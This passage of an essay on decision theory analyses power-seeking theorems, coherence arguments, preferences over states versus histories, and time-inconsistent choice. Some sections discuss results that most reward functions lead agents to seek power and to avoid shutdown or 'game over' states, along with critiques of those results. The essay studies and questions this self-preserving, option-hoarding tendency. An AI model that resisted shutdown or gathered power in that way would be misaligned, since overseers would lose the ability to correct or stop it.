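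For the result to hold in general, the options behind one door must contain a copy of the options behind the other. This means we can turn each option behind the second door into one behind the first by swapping some pairs of states. The states behind the doors must also be unreachable by any other first move. For agents that discount, an option is a whole pattern of visits to states over time, so few environments meet the condition exactly. In those that do, the result applies at every discount factor, although the advantage can disappear. For example, an agent with a discount factor of 0 compares only B with the hall, so the states beyond the hall make no difference to it.

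The condition is easier to meet for agents that care only about their long-run average reward, because we need to compare only the states or cycles in which they can settle. In Pac-Man, a player who dies ends up in a single "game over" state, while one who survives can reach thousands of cycles. According to Turner and colleagues, most reward functions therefore lead such an agent to avoid dying immediately, even though most of them look nothing like the game's score. This version of the result is only about where the agent settles, so a robot that tends not to settle in the middle of a room may still cross it many times.

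### From reward functions to preference orderings

The same reasoning applies to the preference orderings in the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, which rank lotteries as well as sure outcomes:

1. Take any ordering of lotteries that satisfies the axioms, together with its utility function u.
2. Permute the outcomes, for example by swapping A and B. The permuted ordering ranks lottery L above lottery M exactly when the original ordering ranks L above M after we swap A and B in both. This is the same as swapping the utilities of A and B, so the permuted ordering also satisfies the axioms.
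3. Collect all the orderings that we can produce in this way. If three outcomes have different utilities, there are six. Utilities of 0, 1 and 3 give one group of six orderings, and utilities of 0, 2.5 and 3 give another.
4. Compare two options, each of which makes a certain set of lotteries available. If the second set contains a copy of the first, with some pairs of outcomes swapped, then each ordering that favors the first option has a partner that favors the second. In every group, at least as many orderings favor the second option as favor the first.

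"Most orderings" refers to this count within each group, which allows a tie and doesn't specify the size of the majority. The conclusion also extends to some agents that don't always choose the best option. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves a similar result for any decision-making method that depends only on the expected utilities of the outcomes.

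An agent may also take risks to keep its options open. Suppose it can have either an even three-way draw between A, B and C, or a free choice among them. For the agent in the running example, the draw is worth 4/3 and the free choice is worth 3, so it would accept a risk of up to 5/9 of ending up in B instead to get the free choice. The agent with u(A) = 2.5 would accept a risk of up to 7/18. Tarsney shows that in a case like this, any agent that isn't indifferent between all the outcomes will accept some risk. Calculating how much again requires cardinal utilities.

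When neither option contains a copy of the other, the count may depend on the utilities. In an example from Tarsney, adapted here to three outcomes, one option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and face even odds between the other two. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others. An agent with utilities of 0, 2.5 and 3 prefers the first option, by 2.75 to 2.3, because it mainly wants to avoid the one bad outcome. An agent with utilities of 0, 0.5 and 3 prefers the second, by 1.9 to 1.75, because only one outcome has high utility. Both options treat the three outcomes alike, so each agent's preference stays the same in all six ways of assigning its utilities to the outcomes. We therefore can't predict the choice without knowing something about the utilities.

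### Why the result fails for histories

The prediction depends on what the agent is ranking. Suppose it ranks action-observation histories, complete records of what it did and what it observed. It chooses a door, then twice chooses between pressing a button and waiting. If its actions fully determine what it observes, there are eight possible histories, four of which begin with the left door. An agent in B can still press or wait, and each sequence of presses and waits is a different history, even if the button does nothing.

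The left door now leads to as many histories as the right door, and exactly half of all strict rankings of the eight histories put a left-door history at the top. A ranking of histories therefore constrains behavior little. An agent can satisfy all the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms over lotteries of histories without being any more likely to keep A and C within reach.

The result for states holds because different routes can lead to the same state, and entering some states makes others unreachable. Histories, by contrast, never merge, so if the agent always has the same number of actions, every first move leaves it with the same number of possible histories.

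Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also uses outcomes that record what the agent did, but reaches a more mixed conclusion. He assumes that we know nothing about the agent's desires and treats them as a random sample, with no outcome favored in advance. Given any two acts in a single decision, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either one. This is consistent with the result about the doors, where there are three complete plans, ending in A, B and C. The agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans, but two of the three begin with the right door.

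Gallow also finds that an agent whose desires follow a normal distribution is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, which can work against keeping options open. The expected utility of an uncertain act averages over several outcomes, so it is usually middling. An act with a nearly certain outcome is more often the best available, and also more often the worst. In one illustration with three acts, the chances of being chosen range from about 29% to about 38%. An early move that leaves more choices open is part of more plans, but it also makes the future less predictable. In a discussion of a draft of the paper, Gallow wrote that he had no idea which tendency would be stronger in a particular decision.

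### Should every ordering count equally?

Four of the six rankings favor the right door, so an agent would have a two-thirds chance of going right if all six were equally likely. The theorem doesn't show that they are equally likely for a real agent. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

Thorstad (2026) objects in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that an agent acts on its own values, not on permutations of them. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the things he could do to her raises the share of permutations that favor a crime from one-half to three-quarters, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit one.

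The count also depends on how we divide the world into states. Suppose we split B into three states that differ only in the color of the walls, and let the agent choose among them. Three of the five final states are now behind the left door, so three-fifths of the strict rankings favor going left. Thorstad makes a similar point about shutdown. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there. We could accept this, but then designers would have an easy way to make a machine harmless. Or we could reply that a sensible agent would see all these states as much the same, but then we would no longer be giving every permutation equal weight.

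This is a serious problem for the counting argument. A world state has to include everything the agent's preferences depend on. We could leave out the color of the walls if we knew the agent didn't care about it, but we are counting rankings because we don't know what the agent cares about.

Tarsney defends randomly generated utilities only as a way to represent ignorance about an agent's goals, not as a claim about how real agents get them. The count seems a reasonable starting point when we know nothing that distinguishes the outcomes, but we should revise our estimate once we learn how the agent came by its preferences. An agent trained to stop on request, for example, may well have a ranking that few permutations share.

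One version of the prediction doesn't depend on counting. Suppose the hall behind the right door also has a passage to B. The right door now leads to every state the left door leads to, and to others as well, so a patient agent that cares only about where it ends up has no reason to prefer the left door, however it ranks the states. Splitting B into several states doesn't change this. But Tarsney points out that real choices rarely have this form, because most actions rule out something that another action would have kept possible.

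## Preferences over states, final states and whole histories

In the two-door example, a ranking of histories constrained the agent's behavior less than a ranking of states did. Any behavior can be consistent with a ranking of whole histories, whereas a ranking of final states can rule out almost every policy.

### A utility function for any policy

Suppose an agent in the three-state world moves from A to B, back to A, then to B again, and so on forever, although it could go from B to C at any time. A patient agent that ranks C above A and A above B, and cares only about where it ends up, wouldn't do this. But Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used a simple construction to show that some utility function over histories makes even this behavior optimal. Let h be the history so far and a an action, and define

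U(h, a) = 1 if the agent's policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent scores 1 at every step. No policy can score higher, so its own policy is optimal. The same construction works for any policy that doesn't involve chance.

The recipe needs a small change if the agent can be shut down. Suppose its policy leads to shutdown after three steps, for a total of 3. If the agent avoids shutdown by deviating at the third step and then follows the policy for ten more, it scores 2 + 0 + 10 = 12. We can make the original policy optimal again by giving the agent 0 for every step after its first deviation.

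Shakerinava and Rayanbakhsh use almost the same method with rewards, giving +1 for each action that matches a desired policy and −1 for any other. If a goal is just a desired policy of this simple kind, rewards can express every goal.

Shah argues against the idea that results like the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem show that a very intelligent machine must pursue goals in the ordinary sense. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, illustrates his point with a creature that just twitches on the ground. It may value making exactly those twitches, want the exact course of events that includes them, or be indifferent between all outcomes. In each case it maximizes expected utility. Grace also gives the example of a traveler who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveler ends up back where she started with less money, but she wanted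 the trip.

Shah's construction is correct, but it is useless for forecasting, because we can't write down the utility function until we know the whole policy.

### Counting the policies that fit

The situation changes if the agent cares only about the state of the world at some fixed later time. Suppose it can move from its starting state to M1 or M2, and from either of these to E1 or E2, where the process ends. It has two options at the start, two at M1 and two at M2, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 policies that don't involve chance.

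If the agent prefers E1 to E2, it must choose E1 from both M1 and M2. Its first move doesn't matter, so two policies are optimal for this ranking. Another two are optimal for the opposite ranking. The remaining four choose E1 from one middle state and E2 from the other, so they are optimal only if the agent is indifferent between E1 and E2.

Now suppose M1 leads to E1 or E2, while M2 leads to E3 or E4. There are still eight policies, but every one fits some strict ranking. We can put the end that the policy reaches at the top, then rank the two ends reachable from the other middle state to match the policy's choice there. No two choices can conflict, because the agent never faces the same pair of ends twice.

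Merging routes can restrict behavior much more than this. If an agent can move from any of three states to any other or stay put, and has one move left, there are 27 ways to choose a last move for each state. Only three fit a strict ranking, because the agent must go to its favorite state from whichever state it is in.

| Environment | Policies | Policies that fit a strict ranking of the ends |
|---|---|---|
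| Two middle states that share two ends | 8 | 4 |
| Two middle states with two separate ends each | 8 | 8 |
| Three states, every move possible, one move left | 27 | 3 |
| Ten states, every move possible, one move left | 10 billion | 10 |

These counts illustrate a small theorem about agents that always see the current state, know the certain result of every move, and care only about the final state. Suppose that at some time step the agent can move to X or Y from two different places, and its policy picks X from one and Y from the other. If the policy is optimal, X and Y must be equally good, so the final state it reaches from X must have the same utility as the one it reaches from Y. These equalities can form chains, so if final states E1 and E2 must have equal utility, and E2 and E3 must too, then all three have equal utility. A policy whose chains connect all the final states is optimal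 only for an agent that doesn't care which one it reaches. Any other policy is optimal for some utility function that gives at least two final states different values.

A policy of always staying put is an extreme case when every move is possible. The agent stays in A when it could move to B, and stays in B when it could move to A. The same is true of every other pair of states, so no final state can be better than any other.

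The theorem gives a reply to Shah. The claim that an agent maximizes utility rules out some behavior once we add that the utility depends on the state of the world at a time after the action. If the agent can also have any preferences about the steps along the way, the claim no longer rules anything out, because a large enough reward for each chosen move can outweigh any difference between final states.

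This seems to me a good reply to the charge that utility theory is always empty, but it has to assume that the agent cares about later outcomes, which neither theorem establishes. The best reasons to assume it come from how the agent arose. For example, if a training process scores a program only on its results, a program that wastes time going in circles will tend to score badly, and the process will tend to remove that habit.

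The theorem also concerns complete policies, which include choices in states the agent never visits. In a single run, the agent passes through either M1 or M2 and reaches one final state, and whichever one it reaches could be its favorite. To detect an inconsistency, we would have to watch it choose at both M1 and M2 and assume that its ranking hadn't changed in between.

### When two states count as the same

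The count of four out of eight also depends on treating E1 as the same state whichever way the agent got there. If the agent remembers its route, and we include its memory in the state, then E1 and E2 each split in two. The environment becomes a tree with four separate ends, and all eight policies fit again.

Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, raises this problem for anyone who wants to test whether an agent's behavior over time is coherent. The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms concern hypothetical choices at a single moment. To apply them to a series of actual choices, he considers two definitions:

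- An agent is coherent if its choices maximize a single utility function over states, where the value of a state includes the best future the agent can expect from it.
- An agent is coherent if its choices maximize a utility function over complete histories of the universe.

His test case is an agent that pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. Under the first definition, this is incoherent if the agent could have stayed in San Francisco. Under the second, it is coherent, because the agent may rank histories with a round trip above the others. Every possible series of choices is coherent under the second definition, for the reason Shah gives.

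The first definition has the opposite fault, because it excludes goals that seem sensible. Someone may want to write a book that at least one person reads in every year of the next thousand. A snapshot of the world might not show whether they have succeeded, since records of earlier readers may be lost or forged. Shah suggested to Ngo the example of a musician who wants to play the whole of a great song, and who wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing that she had played the rest. Ngo adds that people who care about duty or virtue are also better described as ranking histories, and that almost everyone does so to some extent.

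Even the round trip doesn't strictly violate the first definition. The traveler comes back older and with new memories, so she returns to a different world state from the one she left. We normally ignore such differences. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we say they changed their mind, even though the second offer leads to a state in which they remember refusing the first. But no theorem rules out an agent that cares a great deal about that memory.

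We can't fix this by leaving memories out of the state, because what an agent has learned can matter a great deal. A scout who walks from a safe camp into a dangerous valley and back has gained something if she now knows where the enemy is. If the state leaves out what she knows, her round trip looks pointless.

Ngo concludes that we should stop using formal coherence to predict real behavior and rely instead on a looser, openly subjective idea of goal-directedness. He later added a note that he was no longer confident his two definitions were useful, though he still stood by the main argument. I think he is right that the mathematics doesn't determine which differences between states to ignore. But that isn't a reason to abandon the formal test, because we often have evidence about what an agent ignores. If a traveler has never shown interest in the order she visits cities, we can leave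 the order out and see whether the simpler ranking predicts her next trip.

### Simple explanations and inner conflicts

Another reply to Shah is that we should describe something as maximizing utility only when this is an efficient way to predict it. We can predict a robot that twitches forever from the description "it twitches". Using Shah's utility function instead would require describing the robot's possible histories and the action that scores 1 after each, and would predict nothing more. By contrast, someone who has never seen a chess program's code can predict many of its moves by assuming that it chooses moves that help it win.

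A ranking of states can be much shorter than a full description of a policy. If an agent has two actions available at each of 20 steps, its policy has to specify what it does after each of 1,048,575 possible partial histories. Shah's utility function has to contain all of this information. There are only six strict rankings of three states. If one of these rankings and a map of the available moves correctly predict most of the agent's choices, that is impressive, because very few policies would match the predictions that well by luck.

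This is a good reason to prefer rankings of states when they work. It doesn't show that an agent will behave like a goal-seeker in new situations, because the description that is most efficient for us depends partly on what we don't know. For example, many people find it easiest to think of their laptop as wanting things, but that is a poor guide to what the laptop will do next.

Grace objects on different grounds, arguing that Shah's argument is about what is logically possible, whereas a forecaster wants to know what is likely. Coherence can make some behavior more likely without making any behavior impossible. She also argues that an agent isn't necessarily coherent just because an observer can find a utility function that fits its behavior, since coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs that actually produce the behavior.

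She compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is talking happily. The other can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea, and neither person will give in. The second car is more likely to drive off, because its passengers have a conflict to resolve.

In another of her examples, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and later saves $1 by agreeing to use the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for something no better than what it had for $5. We could say that it wanted exactly this series of purchases. But if it was trying to get good memberships and save money, and weighed these aims differently each time, it has a reason to change, and its owner has a reason to change it. Less wasteful programs may also outcompete it.

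Grace expects such changes to leave an agent with similar but less conflicted aims. For example, an agent that wavers between valuing a red ball at 10 blue balls and at 15 is more likely to settle on 12 than to start valuing the exact sequence of trades it made. If so, pressure toward coherence would usually also make agents pursue recognizable goals more effectively.

This answers the purely logical argument, though how strong the pressure is is still an open question. Grace calls her hypotheses guesses and notes that people still violate the axioms in Allais's choices after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. Her argument is also weaker for an agent whose unusual preferences don't conflict. An agent that values red balls more on Tuesdays has no reason of its own to stop. Its owner might want it to stop if she would refuse to pay 13 for a red ball and it buys her one for 15 because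 it is Tuesday.

### Three restrictions on rankings of histories

Many kinds of preference lie between caring about every detail of a history and caring only about how it ends. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh add three successively stronger axioms to those of von Neumann and Morgenstern. Each restricts how an agent ranks lotteries over finite histories and gives the agent's utility function a simpler form.

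The original axioms alone allow each history to have a utility unrelated to that of any other. An agent may want to go left from a state if it arrived by one route and right if it arrived by another, so its policy generally has to depend on the whole past.

The first new axiom is memorylessness. If two lotteries over futures start in the same state, the agent's preference between them doesn't depend on how it got there. In that case, the utility of a history that begins with step t and continues with τ has the form

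u(t followed by τ) = r(t) + m(t) × u(τ)

Here r(t) is the reward for the step, and m(t) is a positive number that multiplies the utility of everything afterward. An empty history has a utility of 0. The multiplier appears because the agent must rank lotteries over futures the same way whether or not step t comes first. Two utility functions that represent the same ranking of lotteries can differ only in scale, which m(t) changes, and zero point, which r(t) changes.

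Suppose a woman can walk or take the bus to a concert. The bus has a reward of 0 and a multiplier of 1. The walk is pleasant, with a reward of 1, but it tires her and halves her enjoyment of what follows, so its multiplier is 0.5. A rock concert is worth 4 and a folk concert is worth 1.

| Route | Rock concert | Folk concert |
|---|---|---|
| Bus | 0 + 1 × 4 = 4 | 0 + 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Walk | 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 | 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 |

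Her preferences are memoryless, because she prefers the rock concert whichever route she took. But the best route depends on the concert, since she should take the bus to the rock concert and walk to the folk concert. No sum of separate rewards for the route and the concert can produce this pattern, because the first column would require a higher reward for the bus and the second a higher reward for the walk.

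Ordinary summed rewards require the second axiom, additivity. Under this axiom, the agent's preference between two gambles must stay the same when we change its past in one part of each gamble, as long as that part has the same probability in both and the two new pasts match. In practice, the agent can plan each part of a history separately and ignore any parts already settled.

Additivity forces every multiplier that affects utility to be 1. Suppose one coin flip gives the agent a future τ on heads and nothing on tails, and another gives it nothing on heads and τ on tails. These are the same lottery, so the agent is indifferent between them. If step t is added before the heads outcome in both gambles, additivity requires the agent to remain indifferent. The first gamble is now worth ½(r + m × u(τ)), and the second is worth ½r + ½u(τ). If u(τ) isn't 0, these are equal only when m = 1.

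A discount factor is a multiplier that is the same at every step. The agent with a discount factor of 0.9 therefore satisfies memorylessness but not additivity. We can still describe it with plain sums if we treat the discount as a 10% chance that the process ends after each step.

The third and strongest axiom, path-obliviousness, lets us replace parts of a gamble with others that have different starting points and routes, as long as the chances of each final state stay the same. It implies that the agent is indifferent between any two histories with the same start and end. If every state is reachable from some starting state, the utility of a history is then

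u(history) = φ(final state) − φ(first state)

where φ is a potential, as in reward shaping. We got the same formula earlier by scoring each move by the change in utility. Shakerinava and Rayanbakhsh suggest chess, tennis and freestyle swimming as activities where only the result matters. In gymnastics or diving, the way an athlete gets to the end is what the judges score.

A chain of eleven states illustrates how much each axiom simplifies the ranking. There are two ways to get from each state to the next, so the ten steps give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 complete histories.

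| Axioms | What determines a history's utility | Numbers needed for the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann-Morgenstern only | The history as a whole | 1,024 |
| With memorylessness | A reward and a multiplier for each step | 40 |
| With additivity | A reward for each step | 20 |
| With path-obliviousness | The first and final states | 11 |

In this chain, a path-oblivious agent is indifferent between all 1,024 histories, because they all end in the same place. Its ranking is the simplest of the four, but we can't use it to predict which way the agent will go at any step. Restricting what an agent cares about makes its preferences easier to learn, but it helps us predict the agent's behavior only if the agent's options differ in something it still cares about.

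### Goals that ordinary rewards cannot express

In reinforcement learning, a reward usually depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. This excludes some very simple goals. Suppose an agent chooses left or right, returns to the same kind of junction, and chooses again. It wants its two choices to match. Let r₁ and r₂ be the rewards for the first and second choices. Whatever their values,

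[r₁(L) + r₂(L)] + [r₁(R) + r₂(R)] = [r₁(L) + r₂(R)] + [r₁(R) + r₂(L)]

The two matching histories therefore have the same combined reward as the two that don't match. If both matching histories get the highest possible total, the others must get it too, so the agent has no reason to match its choices. Multipliers don't help, because the agent's preferences aren't memoryless. It wants to go left after going left and right after going right.

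Shakerinava and Rayanbakhsh suggest handling such goals by adding information about the past to the state. Here one bit is enough, to record the agent's first choice. We can then give the agent a reward of 1 when its second choice matches the bit.

If rewards can depend on the entire history so far, the original von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms are enough to ensure that rewards can express an agent's preferences in any task with a fixed number of steps. We can give a single reward at the end, equal to the utility of the whole history. But even rewards of this kind can't express some preferences. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) describes an agent that regards certain events as an unacceptable risk. It ranks any plan with some chance of such an event below every plan with none. It compares safe plans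 by expected utility and risky plans only by the probability of disaster.

Suppose two plans each have a 1% chance of disaster, and one offers far better results in the other 99% of cases. This agent is indifferent between them, although it would prefer the better results if there were no risk. Its preferences violate independence. They also violate continuity, because better results can't make up for even a tiny chance of disaster. So no reward function can express the agent's ranking. Colaço Carr and colleagues nevertheless prove that the agent has an optimal policy and can find it by a form of step-by-step planning. Their proof covers tasks with finitely many actions, observations and steps.

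The agent's ranking is still complete and transitive and predicts its behavior, though perhaps not the behavior its designer intended. If every available plan carries some tiny risk, the agent will minimize that risk and ignore everything else.

### How much of the past to remember

The matching agent needs to remember one bit. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, asks how to find the smallest sufficient memory for a much wider class of preferences. In his model, an agent consumes something in each of a fixed number of periods, and its tastes and attitude to risk may depend on its past. People used to a high standard of living, for example, may get less satisfaction from a modest one.

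Haskell treats two histories as equivalent if they meet three conditions. The current physical state must be the same. Any plan for the future must be equally good after either history. And if we extend both histories by the same consumption and the same next state, the results must again be equivalent. The agent can then forget which history occurred and remember only the group of equivalent histories it belongs to. Without the third condition, the agent might merge two histories now and later need to tell them apart.

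He proves that, under his assumptions, this grouping gives the coarsest memory from which the agent can still evaluate its plans one period at a time. One assumption is that the agent never disagrees with its later self about what to do. This memory can still be large. If every detail of the past affects how good the future is, every history forms its own group, and the agent has to remember everything.

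The same idea makes Ngo's examples less troublesome. To tell whether the author has succeeded, we need to know the year and whether any earlier year went by without a reader. For the musician, we need to know how far through the song she is and whether she has played every part up to that point. These are facts about what really happened, so a false memory doesn't count. Once we add them to the state, both goals, which looked like rankings of whole histories, become rankings of final states. Many different pasts still lead to the same enlarged state, so the rankings rule out a lot of behavior.

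But each piece of memory we add can weaken the prediction, as it did when we split E1 and E2 by route. A forecaster should therefore include the parts of the past that there is reason to think the agent cares about and leave out the rest.

### Are complete histories the proper objects of preference?

Many philosophers who study decision theory treat the objects of preference as complete possible worlds, with their entire past and future. They can point out that a preference for one momentary state over another needn't hold at all times. Someone may like wearing a green shirt on weekends and a red one on weekdays, and may pay $1 to swap shirts every Saturday and Monday. As with the coffee and the beer, her preference seems to flip only if we leave out a detail she cares about, in this case the day of the week. If we rank whole histories, she has one stable preference for a weekly pattern.

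Critics mainly object that this leaves the theory with almost no content. A ranking of whole histories could follow a different rule at every moment and still be complete and transitive. The well-known arguments against cyclic preferences, in which an agent trades its way around a loop, would no longer work, because the agent could like histories that contain the loop. Also, no one ever faces a choice between two fully described histories of the universe. A person choosing between jobs thinks about the pay, the work and the commute, and any opinion she has about entire lives probably comes from adding up smaller preferences like these.

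Defenders reply that we can group together histories that differ only in details the agent doesn't care about, and treat each group as a single outcome. The woman with the shirts, for example, doesn't care where each air molecule was a million years ago. If she cares only about which shirt she wears on which day and how much money she has, her ranking does restrict her behavior. She won't pay for a series of swaps that leaves her with the same shirt for next Monday and less money. She can still make choices one after another, since each choice narrows down which group of histories will come about.

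The philosopher Richard Jeffrey showed how to give such groups a utility. If G is a group of histories, such as all those in which a person takes a certain job, its utility is the average over the histories in it, weighted by how probable they are:

U(G) = Σ P(w)U(w) / P(G), summing over the histories w in G

This brings the theory closer to ordinary choices, but it makes the ranking depend on beliefs. Suppose a job has a utility of 10 if the company survives and 0 if it fails. Someone who thinks the company has an 80% chance of surviving gives the job a utility of 8 and prefers it to a safe alternative with a utility of 6. If bad news lowers the chance to 50%, the job's utility falls to 5 and she prefers the alternative, although she ranks the complete histories as before.

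The defenders seem to be right that complete histories are the safest general starting point, because they can represent any goal. But the critics are right that we can't predict anything from a ranking of histories until we say which differences the agent ignores. In the shirt example, our predictions come entirely from the assumption that she cares only about shirts, days and money. Decision theory doesn't supply that assumption, so we have to get it from what we know about her.

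## When later choices depart from the plan

A planner that moves from A to B to reach C still has to make the second move when it gets to B. Until now we have assumed that its ranking stays the same, so it will want to make that move. But it may rank the states differently once it is in B, and then the later ranking determines whether it goes on to C.

In *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, Lotito retells an example with this structure that the economist Peter Hammond gave in 1976. A woman is thinking of trying an addictive drug. Let A be never taking it, B taking it for good and ruining her health, and C taking it for a while and stopping in time. She ranks C above A and A above B, but once she has started, she will be addicted and will prefer B to C. Her present ranking and the available moves suggest that she will try the drug and then stop. But whether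 she stops depends on her later ranking, and foreseeing that ranking may affect whether she starts.

### How a plan goes out of date

An agent is dynamically inconsistent if it later prefers to abandon the plan it first thought best, even though it has learned nothing new and everything has gone as expected. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, showed that this can happen without anything like addiction. His agent enjoys the same things throughout, but it weights each pleasure by how far in the future it is. As time passes, each pleasure gets closer and its weight changes, so the agent starts the plan that looks best today but later prefers a different one.

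The agent is sure to keep to its plan if the weights fall by the same proportion with each step of delay, as they do with a constant discount factor. With a factor of 0.9, a pleasure in 1958 counts 0.9 times as much as the same pleasure in 1957, whether the agent compares them in 1956 or in 1957. Strotz proved that no other way of weighting by distance guarantees that the agent will keep to its plan. Preferences about particular dates don't make the agent depart from it. Someone who especially enjoys champagne on her birthday can plan for it years ahead and will still agree with the plan when the day comes.

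People often give extra weight to whatever is happening now. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, describe a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. Asked in February, nearly everyone would choose the seven hours. On April 1, most people would be inclined to put the work off. The standard model of this adds a second number, β, to the discount factor δ:

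total = u(now) + β × [δu(next step) + δ²u(the step after) + …]

If β is 1, this is ordinary discounting. If β is 1/2 and δ is 1, everything in the future counts half as much as it would in the present, however distant it is. In February the two options then count as 3.5 and 4 hours of work, so the earlier date looks better. On April 1 they count as 7 and 4, so the later date looks better.

### Three ways to choose

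A naive agent follows the plan it currently ranks highest and assumes it will keep ranking that plan highest. The woman in Hammond's example tries the drug, intending to stop, and ends up in B. Naive agents are also easy to exploit with a money pump, a series of trades that leaves them worse off by their own ranking.

A sophisticated agent works backwards from its last decision. It predicts what it will choose there, takes that choice as given, and picks the best plan that it would actually carry out. If the woman is sophisticated, she sees that she can't achieve C, because she would never stop. That leaves A and B, so she doesn't start.

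A resolute agent adopts the plan that is best at the outset and keeps to it, even if it later prefers to do something else. The philosopher Edward McClennen developed this idea in 1990. A resolute woman tries the drug, stops, and reaches C.

The same preferences, both before and after the first move, and the same available moves can therefore lead to any of the three states.

### Four Saturdays

O'Donoghue and Rabin work through a less drastic case. A woman goes to the cinema every Saturday, and the next four films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to her. She has to write a report on one of those Saturdays and miss that day's film. The reward for the report comes later and is the same whenever she writes it, so she only has to compare the films she could miss. When she compares them, she counts a film on a future Saturday at half its value.

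A time-consistent agent, which doesn't halve future costs, writes the report on the first Saturday and misses the film worth 3. The table shows what the other two agents do.

| Saturday | Cost of writing now | Naive agent's expected cost of waiting | Naive choice | Sophisticated agent's expected cost of waiting | Sophisticated choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 2.5 (second Saturday) | Wait | 2.5 (second Saturday) | Wait |
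| Second | 5 | 4 (third Saturday) | Wait | 6.5 (fourth Saturday) | Write |
| Third | 8 | 6.5 (fourth Saturday) | Wait | 6.5 (fourth Saturday) | Would wait |
| Fourth | 13 | None, as she must write | Write | None, as she must write | Would write |

The naive agent always expects to write the report the following week, and so misses the best film. The sophisticated agent knows that on the third Saturday she would put it off again. She would then miss the best film, so she writes the report on the second Saturday. Because she knows this on the first Saturday, she can safely see the first film. Her behavior depends on what she would do on the third Saturday, although she never faces that choice.

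The two agents have the same preferences each week and the same options, but they write the report two weeks apart. They differ only in what they believe about their own later choices. To predict an agent's moves, we already needed its beliefs about the available transitions. If its preferences will change, we also need to know what it expects to choose later.

Self-knowledge doesn't always help. In a companion example, the woman has a coupon for just one of the four films and can't afford another. The benefit is now immediate, and a time-consistent agent waits for the last film, which is worth 13. The naive agent also plans to wait, but she uses the coupon on the third Saturday because she prefers a film worth 8 now to one she values at half of 13. The sophisticated agent predicts that she would do the same on the third Saturday. She therefore expects that on the second Saturday she would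 take the film worth 5, because she would value waiting for the next one at only half of 8. On the first Saturday, waiting would thus lead to the film worth 5, which she values at half that, so she takes the worst film of the four.

O'Donoghue and Rabin don't include resolute agents, but we can add one that adopts its plan on the first Saturday and also halves everything in the future:

| Agent | Writes the report on | Uses the coupon on |
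|---|---|---|
| Time-consistent | First Saturday | Fourth Saturday |
| Naive | Fourth Saturday | Third Saturday |
| Sophisticated | Second Saturday | First Saturday |
| Resolute | Second Saturday | Fourth Saturday |

We couldn't tell the sophisticated agent from the resolute one by watching them write the report, but we could by watching what they do with the coupon. The date of the plan also matters, because if the resolute agent had planned a week earlier, when all four costs lay in the future, she would have chosen the first Saturday for the report.

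Inferring patience from promptness is also risky. Suppose someone must write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday, and will miss a television game worth 3, 8 or 13 to her, respectively. The paper will later earn her a reward worth 12 if she writes it on Friday and 18 if she writes it on either other day. A time-consistent agent writes it on Saturday, for a net gain of 10. A sophisticated agent who gives future costs and rewards half the weight of present ones writes it on Friday. She would prefer to write it on Saturday, but she knows that when Saturday came she would put it off until Sunday.

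Even a slight bias towards the present can do a naive agent a lot of harm. Suppose the future counts 0.9 times as much as the present, and the effort a chore takes grows by 10% a week. Next week's effort always seems slightly smaller than today's, because 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99, so a naive agent keeps waiting. After 20 weeks the chore takes 6.7 times as much effort. A sophisticated agent correctly predicts when she would do the chore if she waited, so she never accepts a delay that raises the effort by more than about 11%. When rewards are immediate, small losses can instead add up for the sophisticated agent, through the kind of unraveling that made her miss the better films.

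People seem to be partly naive and partly sophisticated. O'Donoghue and Rabin point out that smokers often fail to quit while predicting that they will have the willpower tomorrow, which looks naive. They also point out that people join savings schemes that tie up their money, which only a sophisticated agent would want as a means of self-control.

### Paying for fewer options

A commitment device removes a later option or penalizes it. On the first Saturday, the sophisticated woman with the coupon values the last film at 6.5 and the one she is about to see at 3. She would therefore give up to 3.5 in present utility to have a friend lock the coupon away until the fourth week. The naive woman would give up nothing, because she expects to wait anyway.

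The best-known case is Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Strotz, whose article takes its epigraph from the story, also mentions Christmas clubs, savings plans that people join despite low returns. He chose to have his own salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a retirement scheme that takes money from each paycheck, charges a penalty for withdrawals and requires a month's notice to leave.

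We couldn't predict from a ranking of present states that Odysseus would have himself tied to the mast, since he would rather stand freely on deck. A planner with a stable ranking wouldn't tie itself up either, because it could listen to the Sirens' song and sail on. The earlier results about agents keeping their options open concern such planners, whereas an agent that expects to misuse an option may give something up to get rid of it.

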